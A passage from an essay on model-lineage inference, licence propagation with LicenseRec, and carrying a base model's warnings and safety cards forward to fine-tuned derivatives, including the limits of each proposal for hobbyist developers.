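*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for recovering the order in which models were made from one another, without seeing their weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and models made from it inherit this. By comparing these probabilities, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, against 17% or less for random guesses. It could in principle work on paid models whose providers reveal the probabilities. But the researchers tested it on 25 small family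 trees they built themselves, and the 74% depends on having examples of the data used at every step, which few downstream developers would have. The method also does not cover merged models.

### Carrying terms and warnings forward

A developer who has found the base model still has to pass on its terms. Jewitt and colleagues built LicenseRec, a prototype that recommends a licence for an application. It finds the licences that are compatible with every upstream component and ranks them by how often developers use them. It could recommend at least one licence for 86.4% of the conflicts the team had found between models and applications.

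No developer changed a licence to resolve these conflicts. The paper describes them as fixed because a compatible licence existed. It found none for the other 13.6%, or about 17,500 links, where the developer might have to choose a different model. Wang and colleagues came closest to a real trial by reporting conflicts to developers, who fixed only a few of them and left most of the reports unanswered.

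LicenseRec also depends on correct licence labels, and it does not copy notices, use restrictions or model cards into the application. Later developers would learn more about forbidden uses from an added file with the model's original terms, which machine-learning licences commonly require, than from a new label.

A hosting site could add a model's warnings to the pages of its derivatives without waiting for developers to do so. Hugging Face already shows the name of a derivative's declared parent, but no major site appears to copy the parent's listed limitations onto the derivative's page. Chae and colleagues propose that platforms automatically pass on information about a model's origins, but leave this for future work. Horwitz and colleagues similarly suggest using a map of model relationships to pass information about a base model's known biases down to its descendants.

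Horwitz and colleagues tested a way to guess missing facts about a model from other models with the same parent. The guessed licence was right 85% of the time, compared with 49% for always guessing the most common licence. An error rate of about one in seven is too high for legal purposes. Guesses about behaviour would need even more caution, because fine-tuning can make two models with the same parent behave very differently.

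When a model names its parent, a site can copy the parent's limitations without guessing, but this would miss the many derivatives that name no parent. It could also spread claims that are no longer true. A site could reduce that risk by copying only warnings, never favourable test results, and by labelling them as statements about the base model that nobody has checked for the new version. The hobbyist in the clinic case would then only need to name the university's model to pass on the sentence about dosages, provided the site had already copied that sentence onto the university's page.

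### Keeping the documents true

Chae and colleagues address outdated claims by including a notice in their proposed safety card that limits its safety claims to one specific release. The notice also states that anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model "must update or replace" the card with new evaluations. They recommend at least spot-checking the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning. They also recommend that the card's new author add the changes to the model's recorded history and mark which parts of the old card are still valid.

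The notice is legally binding only if a licence requires people to follow it, and nobody appears to have tried the template on a real chain of models.

Completing the template could be a lot of work for a small developer. It covers the model's training history, attempts to bypass its safeguards, medical and legal advice, self-harm, child safety and bias. A hobbyist could not answer the questions about how the company trained the base model. A spot check would be manageable but would provide weak evidence. If 20 harmful prompts produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

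In reply to concerns about cost, Chae and colleagues argue that a voluntary system lets developers match their effort to the risk, and that doing nothing may invite stricter regulation. The prospect of regulation will matter more to a company than to a hobbyist, whom a regulator is unlikely to find. A very short update would be more realistic for the hobbyist, who could write "4-bit version of the university's summariser; not retested" in under a minute and link to the university's card. The software firm would then know where to look for warnings and that it could not rely on the old test results.

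### Text that nobody reads

Longer model cards may go unread. Chae and colleagues acknowledge legal research that found compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They respond that those disclosures were for consumers, while model cards are for readers with technical skills. This is only partly reassuring, because some developers don't read model cards either.

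A better remedy is software that can check some warnings even if nobody reads them. The base model's card might contain the machine-readable entry "drug dosages: untested", and a firm building on the model might label its product as a tool for patient records. The firm's release software could connect the two and block the release until someone entered a test result or explained why none was needed.

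Such a program could reliably match warnings to products only if authors used an agreed list of terms, and the AIBOM fields for limitations don't require one. The program also couldn't judge whether a test was adequate, and an employee in a hurry could type "not applicable" to get the release through.
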